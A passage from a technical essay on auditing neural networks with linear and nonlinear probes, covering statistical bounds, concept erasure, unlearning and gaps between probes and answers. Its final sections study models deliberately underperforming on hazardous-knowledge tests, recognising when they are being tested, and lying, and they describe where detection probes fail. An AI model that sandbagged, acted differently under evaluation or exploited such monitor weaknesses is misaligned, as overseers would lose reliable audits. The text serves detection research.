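Noise can therefore hide a real collision. Even an architecture that averages its patches, and so in theory ignores their order, may give slightly different results when the patches are shuffled. The auditor should process both members of a pair under the same settings, after first checking that repeated runs of one input match exactly. Cakiroglu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing the pictures right after preprocessing. If two pictures are identical at that point, and the network receives no other information from the originals, no later layer can distinguish them.

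Treating any difference smaller than the noise as zero can create false collisions. Suppose the two members' average activation vectors are a distance d apart and each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible accuracy from a single run is Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is a tenth of σ, that accuracy is only 52%, but averaging 100 runs with independent noise would reduce the noise by a factor of ten and raise the accuracy to 69%.

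Matched pairs are useful even when they don't collide, because comparing them can reveal a trace that a yes-or-no readout misses. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts the encoded content of hidden parts of a video. They checked whether its prediction was closer to the encoding of the scene with the ball or without it. In one version of the network, by 0.27 seconds after the ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to the empty scene in all 60 cases. But it was less so than in a control where no ball had ever appeared. On a scale where 0 means equally close to both scenes and negative values mean closer to the empty one, the score was −0.030 with the hidden ball and −0.094 in the control. The gap persisted at every later step, up to 3.47 seconds.

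### Failures that carry weight

Without structural evidence, the auditor has to argue from failed probes, and the strength of that argument depends on how well the probes can find a signal. The argument is much stronger if the same probe recovers a weak planted signal and if a model given the raw input scores high, which shows that there was a signal to find. The score on new examples should also stay flat as the training data and the probe's capacity grow. Most of Nadaf's five unreadable combinations of model and task fall short of this standard because their control scores were so high. A flat curve is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. On Lee and Kondor's parity puzzles, every probe below the required degree stayed at chance, but a probe of the required degree solved the puzzle.

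The auditor also needs to report how large an effect the data rule out. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that its own classifier's near-chance accuracy does not establish equivalence to chance. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, researchers should set a margin before seeing the data, within which any effect would be too small to matter. They can then claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

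Suppose a probe has 51.5% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question, and the auditor has decided in advance that any accuracy within 3 points of 50% is negligible. The standard error is √(0.515 × 0.485 / n) for n independent test examples.

| | 400 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 95% interval | 46.6–56.4% | 50.5–52.5% |
| Significantly different from 50%? | No | Yes |
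| 90% interval | 47.4–55.6% | 50.7–52.3% |
| Within the 47–53% margin? | No | Yes |
| Minimum detectable effect | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |

The smaller test finds no significant difference, but its result is compatible with an accuracy of 55%. The larger test finds a difference and shows that it is negligible by the auditor's own standard. The last row uses the rule from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) that a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors.

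An auditor who has not chosen a margin can report the tightest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for AUCs, because with more than 11,000 paired trials even a trivial effect would be significant. For a score above chance, the margin is

δ = score − chance + 1.645 × standard error,

which gives 5.6 points for the smaller test in the example and 2.3 for the larger one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such margins exclusion bounds and distinguishes them from a finding of equivalence, which needs a margin chosen beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the term "bounded absence". One of its probes gave an interval from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, and the paper concludes only that any effect is smaller than 0.4 at that sample size.

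The formula for the standard error assumes independent examples, but patches from the same picture are not independent. An accuracy of 51.5% could mean that the probe is barely better than chance for everyone, or that it is always right for 3% of people and at chance for the rest, since 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515. The second case could matter a great deal in a privacy audit. The bound applies only to the probe that the auditor trained, not to the information in the activations.

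### Was the ternary model's knowledge absent?

Malik and colleagues called specialist knowledge "substantially absent" from their ternary model, whose weights take only three values. They based this on a linear probe of its final layer, which scored 26.19%, compared with 43.76% for the original model and 25% expected by chance. They trained the probe on 8,000 exam questions and tested it on 14,042 others.

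This is good evidence about what a linear probe can read at that layer. The ternary model's score has a standard error of 0.37 points and a 90% interval of 25.6% to 26.8%. The upper end is only 1.8 points above chance, about a tenth of the original model's lead of 18.8 points. The original model's score shows that 8,000 examples were enough to train the probe when the answer was easy to read.

The interval excludes 25%, but the small excess may not reflect any knowledge, because a probe that always gave the most common letter would probably score about as well. Before a round of fine-tuning, the ternary model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions and got 22.97% right. "A" must be the right answer to roughly 23% of them, so the other three letters average nearly 26%.

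The claim of absence is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers checked the probe only on linear signals, and they report no nonlinear probe and no results for the model's other 23 layers. They found that the ternary model's activations were about as varied as the original's, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in use) of 602 for the ternary model and 558 for the original. This rules out a collapse into a few directions but doesn't show what information the directions carry.

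In the strict sense, the information is probably still there, because activations that determine the question also determine its answer. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof assumes weights from a continuous distribution, so it does not cover ternary weights. However, they found no collisions in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. More likely, the ternary model has lost much of its ability to work out the answers. Its accuracy on a separate set of difficult science questions fell from 38.5% to 27.1%, which fits this explanation.

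### Erasing a property from linear probes

Some methods remove a property on purpose, and a low linear score is then the expected result. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with a property. For a yes-or-no property Y, coded as 1 or 0, the version that uses each example's label is

h′ = h − (μ₁ − μ₀)(Y − p),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the property, and p is the share of examples that have it. Afterwards both groups have the same average, so the best logistic probe ignores the activations, as with the exclusive-or.

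The formula guarantees nothing about nonlinear probes. For example, LEACE would not change the two concentric circles because their averages already match, so a quadratic probe would still separate them.

Even a model built only from linear scores can reveal an erased property indirectly. In *Linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) prove that under certain assumptions a linear classifier with two classes cannot recover the property, but they construct classifiers with more classes that can. Suppose, for example, that the activation is a single number h. Examples with the property have h = 0, and the rest are split equally between −1 and 1, so both groups average 0. A classifier with the scores −2h, 1 and 2h for its three classes picks the first class at −1, the second at 0 and the third at 1, so its choice reveals whether an example has the property.

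Researchers have also tried to erase properties so that nonlinear probes can't recover them. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), keeps only some dimensions of the activations. The property became harder to recover as LEOPARD kept fewer dimensions, and in some configurations nonlinear probes did little better than chance. These results cover only the probes tested, so another probe might still recover the property. Discarding dimensions can also destroy other information.

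A linear score can also fall without any attempt to erase the property from the activations. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied 30 small networks trained to suppress one of their 16 outputs. Further training on only the other 15 outputs shrank the encoder's weights for the suppressed feature from 0.2000 to 0.0025. The AUC of a linear probe for the feature was 0.194 lower than in a comparison where the training inputs lacked the feature, but nonlinear information about the feature survived.

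### Whether unlearning deletes anything

Recent audits of machine unlearning have found that information often remained in models despite low scores. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), image classifiers seemed to have forgotten whole categories, but linear probes of their internal features could recover performance on those categories. The unlearning methods had mainly changed the weights of the final classifier.

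Recovery alone does not prove that the network remembers the deleted pictures, because a network that has learned to recognise many animals may have features that distinguish an animal it has never seen. To support a claim of deletion, the auditor would have to show that probes recover no more from the unlearned network than from a network trained without the deleted data, within a margin chosen in advance.

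Reisizadeh and colleagues audited language models by training a decoder at each layer to write out the answers to questions about the removed material. An unlearning method called RMU, which disturbs the activations directly, had looked effective under linear probes. In a test of hazardous biological knowledge, its multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods. Yet the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the others. An auditor who relied on linear probes or multiple-choice scores would have ranked the methods wrongly.

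The decoders' scores may overstate what the models retained. Another test used 400 questions about 20 invented authors, 80% for training the decoder and 20% for testing it. Each author had about 20 questions, so the decoder could have learned facts about an author from the training answers and reused them on the test questions. Running the same decoder on a model never trained on the authors would measure this effect.

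Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model to resist such decoders. On the invented authors, the share of answers that matched the facts fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, and a measure of leakage over 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. These results do not support their description of the outcome as perfect forgetting. On news articles, the same method reduced a score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.9, but the score rose to 26.8 after brief further training on a small part of the removed material. With a competing method, it rose from 0.0 to 41.3. Comparison with a model that had never seen the articles would show how much of these increases was recovered and how much was newly learned.

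## When a probe succeeds but the model's own answers fail

In many audits, the auditor asks the model questions and grades its answers without examining its activations. A low score can then come from a failure in the last steps that turn activations into words, even if the activations contain the information.

### The answer as a readout

A language model chooses its next word from the last layer's vector at the last token, h. The output layer has one weight vector per word, and a word's score is the product of its weight vector and h. Suppose the auditor allows only "yes" and "no", and let u be the difference between the weight vectors for those two words. As Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) explain in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the answer is then the sign of a single number, the margin:

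m = u·h.

The model answers "yes" if m is positive and "no" if it is negative, so its output layer works like a linear probe of h with a fixed direction, u, and a fixed threshold, zero. An auditor who trains a probe, w·h + b, on the same vector can fit both the direction and the threshold to the labels. The best linear probe of h is therefore at least as accurate as the model's answers.

If the model does worse than the probe, its direction or its threshold may be wrong. For example, suppose the margin is always close to 5 when the right answer is "yes" and close to 3 when it is "no". The model always answers "yes", although a threshold of 4 would make every answer correct.

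When a model's answers are at chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUC of the margin, which doesn't depend on the threshold, with the AUC of a linear probe.

| Margin | Linear probe | Their diagnosis | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Miscalibrated | A different threshold |
| Near 0.5 | High | Concealed | Access to the activations |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Absent | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

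### A model that always answered "yes"

In one study's main experiment, researchers gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe of layer 18, tested on logical structures not in its training data, had an AUC of 0.964.

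But the margin already had an AUC of 0.887. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and if the margins were normally distributed, only about two in a million would be negative. Moving the threshold to the median margin raised accuracy to 81.0%. This required knowing that half the conclusions were valid, but not which ones. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%.

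The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in this model to 0.010 and 0.008 in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. An auditor who can see the model's output scores should therefore compute the margin's AUC before concluding that a probe has found hidden knowledge.

A new threshold won't fix every failure in the output path. The largest model was 94.3% accurate when restricted to the two words but 84.8% accurate when it could write freely, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Reversing those answers would give an AUC of 0.97, so the model had the information but attached it to the wrong letters.

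In a second task, an ant moved around a grid and the model had to say whether a stated final position was correct. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so the stated position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered "yes". On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. On paths of four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.538 and 0.581, and Villuri and colleagues concluded that there was nothing to recover.

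On the long paths, the linear probe's AUC of 0.581 probably reflects a weak signal rather than none, because an AUC at chance would have a standard error of about 0.014 if half of the 1,600 trials were valid. The question also requires a comparison, so a linear probe could fail even if the activations encoded the ant's true endpoint linearly. Probing for the ant's coordinates would test whether they do.

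### Angles in photographs

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model that reads the encoder's patch vectors. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, used photographs of hands to test whether such models can measure how far each finger is bent. In the main results, a linear probe was off by an average of 6.1 degrees, a model's written answers by 20.0, and a lightly fine-tuned model by 6.5, but each figure comes from a different model.

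| Model | Linear probe | Best written answers | Written answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (image encoder only) | 6.14° | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.28° | 20.0° | 7.45° |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.59° | – | 6.51° |

The Qwen row is the fair comparison, and the gap there is still large: the probe's error is 7.28 degrees, against 20.0 for Qwen's written answers. But much of that gap may have little to do with what the activations contain. The angles have a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees for the thumb and 13.0 to 16.2 for the other fingers. If they are roughly normally distributed, always guessing each finger's average would give an error of about 10 degrees, half that of the written answers. Qwen may have reported the wrong angle or used the wrong scale, whereas the probe learned which angle and scale to use from its 6,400 labelled photographs. The drop from about 10 degrees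 to 7.28 is therefore a better measure of what the activations contributed than the drop from 20.0.

In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by training a linear probe on the same vector that the output layer takes as input. Three vision-language models received two views of an object and had to classify its rotation as small, medium or large. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 15.4 to 31.5, which was 17.3 to 19.2 points higher than the models' answers. The output layer therefore did not use some of the information about the size of the rotation that a linear probe could read from the same input.

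For exact angles, the probes and the answers differed by at most 1.4 points. At least 91.8% of the models' answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, and this hardly changed when the researchers removed the pictures.

### Faults in robot sensor data

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests language models on sensor recordings from industrial robots. The models diagnosed faults badly. To find out why, the study probed one of them, Qwen3-4B, and asked it the same questions about the same recordings.

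| | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |
| The model's answers | 37% | 13% |
| Linear probe, trained model | 83% | 49% |
| Linear probe, untrained copy | 84% | 52% |
| Linear probe of simple signal statistics | 83% | 30% |

The model answered "fault" for every recording, although only about 38% had one. Always answering "no fault" would have scored about 62%, which is a fairer baseline for the probe than 50%. The probe still did much better, so the model had access to information that its answers didn't reflect. But the untrained copy and the simple statistics did equally well, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model had learned anything about faults.

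FactoryBench attributes the failure to the readout, but its probe read layer 2. The model answers from its last layer, and the information may have been lost or changed form in between. Probing the final vector and measuring the margin between "yes" and "no" would show whether the information reached the output layer.

FactoryBench concludes that the model lacks a learned representation of the type of fault. With 61 test items, the standard error is about 6 points, so the probe scores for the trained and untrained networks are indistinguishable. Training therefore did not make the type of fault noticeably easier for a linear probe to read, but the information isn't necessarily absent, since both probes scored far above 17%.

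### When a failure counts as perceptual

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tried to separate failures of seeing from failures of answering. They generated traffic scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was walking left or right, and trained linear probes throughout several small vision-language models. When a model fails, they call the failure perceptual if a linear probe of its last layer also fails, and cognitive if the probe succeeds. For example, InternVL3.5 was close to chance at saying which of a truck's blinkers was on at 5 metres, although a probe of its final vector was almost perfect.

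Linear probes make sense at the last layer because only a linear step remains before the model picks a word, so information in any other form can no longer affect that word. But the word "perceptual" suggests that the model never extracted the detail from the picture, and a failure at the last layer can't establish that. In a footnote, Theodoridis and colleagues say that by "absent" they mean only "not linearly encoded".

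In the image encoders Theodoridis and colleagues tested, linear probes of the average patch vector could barely identify which blinker was on. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the probes scored about 85% on one model and 73% on another at 5 metres, on a scale where 0% is chance. Similar probes could partly read a pedestrian's walking direction from the same two models' image encoders, but the direction was hard to read from the language models that process the encoders' output. The researchers therefore attribute this failure at short distances to the language model. They still define it as a perceptual failure, for which they suggest improving the image encoder.

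Averaging each half of the picture separately also dilutes the pedestrian a lot. At 30 metres, a pedestrian occupies about 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 picture, which is 0.2% of the whole area and only about 0.4% of one half.

To justify the label "perceptual", an auditor should first train a nonlinear local probe on the encoder's patches on and around the pedestrian. If the probe can predict the walking direction, the encoder has captured the information and the failure occurs later in the model. If the probe fails at every layer, the auditor should try a global probe that reads all the patches and their positions, because the encoder may have moved the information to other patches. Both probes should detect a planted signal of realistic strength, and their scores should have stopped improving with more data. The study used 400 training pictures per class at each distance, which may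 be too few for a global probe.

The auditor also needs to estimate the best achievable performance by training a network on the pixels at the resolution the encoder receives. If that network succeeds while both probes fail, "perceptual failure" is a reasonable description, although the result doesn't prove that the information is absent.

### The probe's own training data

A probe may learn from its labelled examples to compute an answer that the model hasn't computed, so it can succeed even when the model doesn't know the answer or couldn't act on it.

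*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) examined this objection using engineering sketches written as text. Eight language models received the coordinates of lines, circles and other elements and had to choose which of eight relations, such as "parallel" or "tangent", held between two of them. The score was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every relation equal weight. Linear probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Chance was 0.125. Correcting for the models' preferences for particular answers raised their scores to only 0.142 to 0.380, so most of the gap remained.

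The probe dataset contained up to 15,000 examples per relation, including those held out for testing. With that much data, decision trees given only the raw coordinates scored 0.697, almost as high as the probes. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with just 50 examples per relation, or 400 in total.

| Model | Answers without training | Trees on raw coordinates | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model |
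|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.484 | 0.611 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.627 | 0.680 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.475 | 0.624 | 0.699 |

With the same 400 examples, the probes beat the trees by 0.13 to 0.15, so the labels alone don't explain the probes' success. Probing untrained copies of the models with 400 examples would show how much of this advantage comes from what the models learned. With the full data, probes on untrained copies scored 0.475 to 0.546.

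An auditor can also test the probe on kinds of examples it was not trained on. Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) holds out types of reasoning error. Even then, the probe may rely on a shortcut. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe for valid conclusions still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusions used the same words in swapped roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This larger gap is much better evidence that the model had checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

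Causal interventions test whether the model can use the information a probe finds. Liang and colleagues added noise to one element of a sketch and then restored its original activations at a single layer. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75 to 84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. This shows that the probe's prediction depends on those activations, but it doesn't show that the model's answer does. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "parallel", the model switched to that answer in at most 7.0% of cases, no more reliably than when they pushed in random directions.

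Theodoridis and colleagues had more success with this kind of steering. Moving activations along a probe's direction could make a model leave a pedestrian out of its description or name the other blinker, but it did not work for walking direction. A failed steering attempt is weak evidence that a model can't use the information, because the relevant direction in activation space may vary between inputs.

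Wang and colleagues tested whether models could use decoded information when they received it in words. They trained a small decoder on other sets of objects to read the size of a rotation from the image encoder, then added its prediction to the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on eight rotation tasks rose from 46.8% to 58.0%, compared with 51.2% after fine-tuning. Adding predictions taken from other examples instead lowered accuracy to 44.4%. The model could therefore use the information once it was in the prompt, but the decoder had learned from labels how to compare the two views, so the result doesn't show that the model could compare them itself.

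### Fine-tuning as a test of latent information

Fine-tuning is a natural way to test whether a model could report information that its answers don't reveal. Shkolnikov used LoRA, as did Liang and colleagues. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Shkolnikov interprets the improvement as evidence that the models already encoded the angles but had not been trained to express them in text.

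However, as Liang and colleagues warn, fine-tuning can also change the activations. In Gemma 3, it raised the R² of Shkolnikov's linear probe from 0.505 to 0.530 at the first layer tested and from 0.181 to 0.283 at the last. Before fine-tuning, much of the linearly readable information had disappeared by the last layer, so the improvement came partly from changes in the activations and not only from reading them better.

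Success on new tasks doesn't settle the question either. In *HandVQA* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about hand joints got better at recognising gestures without being trained on them. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, but a newly learned visual skill could also transfer to gestures.

A stricter test is to freeze every layer up to the site and train only the layers after it. If the site includes all positions at that layer, and no information bypasses it, any success on new examples must come from information already there. The retrained layers are in effect a global probe that starts from the model's own weights. But they can learn the task from the labels, so the auditor should run the same test on an untrained copy.

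The less training a model needs to show an ability, the harder it is to argue that the training supplied it. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% by changing one threshold, which can't have taught the model any logic. But if light fine-tuning fails, the information may still be present, because the additions to the model may be too small or the examples too few to make it usable.

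## Drawing a verdict from a low audit score

An auditor can narrow down the cause of a low score by running the tests in a fixed order. The order matters because the auditor learns little from a strong probe's failure if the input never contained the property, and may learn little from its success if the probe does equally well on an untrained network.

### The order of the tests

1. Train the strongest available model on the network's raw input to set the ceiling. If this model also scores near chance, stop, because the input may not contain the information.
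2. Set two floors: the score with shuffled labels and the score on an untrained copy of the network. Repeat both for every probe that follows, since stronger probes often have higher floors.
3. Train a linear probe at one position, and repeat it at every layer.
4. Train a nonlinear probe on the same vectors.
5. Add the neighbouring positions, with a linear and a nonlinear version of the local probe.
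6. Train global probes, starting with an attention probe and ending with a small transformer that receives position vectors.
7. If every probe fails, plant signals of known strength and check whether the same probes find them.

In a privacy audit, the more important floor is the shuffled-label score, because anyone who receives the activations can train a probe to recover the information, whether the network learned it or only passed it along. In an audit of what a model has learned, the untrained copy's score matters more.

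| Pattern of scores | What the auditor can conclude | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is near chance | Nothing about the network | A stronger model of the input, or better labels |
| The linear probe beats both floors | Present in linear form | An intervention, to see whether the network uses it |
| Only the nonlinear probe succeeds at that position | Present there, but not readable with this linear probe and label | An exact linear fit, and other versions of the label |
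| The local probe is the first to succeed | Spread over neighbouring positions | The same probe with neighbours from another input |
| The global probe is the first to succeed | Located elsewhere, or spread over distant positions | A one-position probe where the attention weight is highest |
| A probe succeeds equally well on the untrained copy | Present, with no evidence that the network learned it | Much smaller training sets |
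| Every probe fails but finds the planted signals | Not found, within a stated bound | Other layers, or pairs that differ only in the property |
| Every probe fails and misses the planted signals | No verdict | More data or better-trained probes |

### Three invented audits

The three audits in this table and all their numbers are invented. The scores are accuracies in percent, with chance at 50. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the score on an untrained copy of the network.

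| Test | Road signs | Speaker's age | Shopping lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the raw input | 97 | 88 | 98 |
| Linear, one position | 51 / 50 | 50.4 / 56 | 62 / 61 |
| Nonlinear, one position | 52 / 50 | 50.9 / 61 | 64 / 62 |
| Local | 52 / 51 | 50.2 / 61 | 67 / 66 |
| Global | 93 / 63 | 50.7 / 68 | 96 / 95 |

In the road-sign audit, an image encoder receives photographs with two speed-limit signs, and a probe predicts whether they show the same number. Probes on and around the left-hand sign fail because they never receive the other sign. The transformer probe reaches 93%, and when the auditor replaces one sign's vectors with another sign's, this probe's prediction changes to match in 91% of cases. The information is present but spread over positions. The probe, rather than the encoder, may have compared the signs, but training clearly made the numbers easier to read.

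In the speech audit, a company has tried to remove speakers' age group from the vectors it shares. The auditor tests the probes on one clip from each of 10,000 speakers, having decided in advance to treat accuracy between 47% and 53% as negligible. The highest score, 50.9%, has a 90% interval of 50.1% to 51.7%, and the other three intervals also lie within the margin. The auditor then plants a signal that matches the age group in 60% of clips, so an ideal probe would be 60% accurate. The linear probe reaches 59.6%. When the signal is an exclusive-or at one position, the nonlinear probe reaches 58.9%, and when it is an exclusive-or across two distant positions, the transformer reaches 57.2%. The auditor's verdict is "not found" rather than "absent".

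In the shopping audit, a language model reads a list of prices, and a probe predicts whether they add up to more than $100. The probe scores 96% on the trained model and 95% on an untrained copy, so the probe must have learned to add up the prices from its labelled examples. With only 300 labelled lists, it scores 66% on the trained model and 65% on the untrained one. The prices are present at the site, but there's no evidence that the model added them up.

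### Two opposite mistakes

It is a mistake to conclude from a low linear score that information is absent, as Malik and colleagues did with the specialist knowledge of their compressed language model. It is also a mistake to conclude that the information is present in nonlinear form.

Park, Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues (2025) come close to the second mistake in an appendix to *Hyperspectral Variational Autoencoders for Joint Data Compression and Component Extraction*. They compressed satellite measurements of sunlight by a factor of 514, then probed the 32 compressed numbers at each location for four properties of the atmosphere. They write, "Poor linear probe performance suggests that relevant information exists in the latent space" (the compressed numbers), and add that extracting it requires nonlinear transformations.

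In context, the sentence explains why they went on to train nonlinear probes, which was the right next step. Those probes raised R² from 0.55 to 0.81 for ozone and from 0.79 to 0.93 for cloud cover, so for these two properties there was indeed information that the linear probes had missed. But the evidence for it is the higher nonlinear score. A poor linear score alone points weakly the other way, because it is almost certain if the information is absent and only possible if it is present. Suppose absence and presence are equally likely beforehand, and the linear probe scores low in 95% of cases where the information is absent and in 40% where it is present. After a low score, the probability of absence is

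0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 70%.

In the same appendix, Park and colleagues interpret a small gain from a nonlinear probe as a sign that the compression lost information. That doesn't follow either, since the gain would also be small if all the information were in linear form. R² rose only from 0.47 to 0.51 for formaldehyde and from 0.12 to 0.20 for nitrogen dioxide. The low scores for these two gases have at least three possible explanations. The compression may have lost the information. The spectra may never have contained enough of it, since the target values also depend on other data, and Park and colleagues don't report the best score achievable from the uncompressed measurements. The encoder may also have spread the information over several locations, while the probes read only one at a time.

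### False assurance and false alarm

In a safety audit, a missed danger gives false assurance, and a danger that isn't there gives a false alarm. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model holds the information. Let s be the audit's sensitivity, the chance that it finds information that is present, and let f be its false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the information is present anyway is

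p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With p = 30% and f = 5%, a low score lowers the probability to 8% if the audit's sensitivity is 80%, but only to 28% if its sensitivity is 15%. If wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the auditor should clear it only when the probability is below 1 in 21, which requires a sensitivity of at least about 89%.

When few models hold the dangerous information, most alarms are false. If 1% of models hold it, and an audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 14% of alarms are correct. This is tolerable if an alarm leads to a further test, but not if it automatically blocks a release.

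In tests for hazardous knowledge, the low score often comes from the model's own answers. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic warns that models could deliberately underperform on such tests, either because humans instruct them to or by their own choice. Probing the activations can help to detect this, but as with the shopping lists, a strong probe trained on enough labelled questions may learn the subject itself. The fairest floor is the probe's score on a similar model whose training data did not include the hazardous material.

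Tests for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can produce both false positives and false negatives. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The standard training data paired benchmark questions with casual requests from users. A second probe's training data added conversational test prompts and ordinary requests rewritten in a benchmark format. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

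| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe with balanced formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Harmful requests from two safety test sets | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to recognise the format, since it wrongly flagged nearly every reformatted request and missed every conversational test. Balancing the formats largely fixed this, but all the conversational tests came from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that collection. Neither probe flagged any of the 920 prompts from the safety test sets. That could be a serious miss, or it could be correct, because the model may represent a bare harmful request as real misuse. The labels can't settle this because they are based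 on where each prompt came from, not on how the model represented it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A probe built from simple contrasting pairs generalised to unseen benchmarks in six open models. But benchmarks tend to share a format, so this doesn't fully answer Devbunova's objection.

Low scores on an audit scale can also be misread. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 using evidence from inside the model. The judge gave 43% of them a score of at least 6, meaning that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The model was not necessarily unaware in the other 57%, because scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and awareness with no visible effect. Even a score of 1 means only that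 awareness was "absent from the readouts".

### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates audits with different amounts of access, data and compute. Auditors with the least access saw only a model's output. Those with more also saw its output scores, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data was measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by the number of parameters in the auditor's probe.

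| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a classifier's bias between two groups | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting responses that a developer has swapped | AUC rises by about 0.19 from chance | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies by language models | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUC, each further layer at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

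The bias between two groups is a property of the outputs, so access to hidden layers adds little. For swapped responses, an auditor with the lowest level of access saw only a yes-or-no answer, and no amount of data raised the AUC above 0.5. An auditor who got that score might blame the probe, but the yes-or-no answers didn't contain the information it needed.

For detecting lies, more transcripts could partly make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. The benefit of access varied between models because the AUC from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma.

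These lies came from models that were told to deceive. On other kinds of lies, such as falsely claiming not to know something, the AUC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 with the most data and full access. More training data generally lowered this AUC, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the probes could read hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have detected traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor who validated such a probe only on instructed lies would greatly overstate its sensitivity to other kinds of lies.

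The probes were also given an average over all the tokens of a reply, so they could easily have missed a signal present at only a few tokens. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. Their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so the audits look somewhat better than they would in a typical run.

### Reading activations in plain language

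A probe can find only the property it was trained to predict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a far more expressive method that needs no labels for the property. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a short text z. A second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector, AR(z). The researchers train both to minimise

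E‖h − AR(z)‖².

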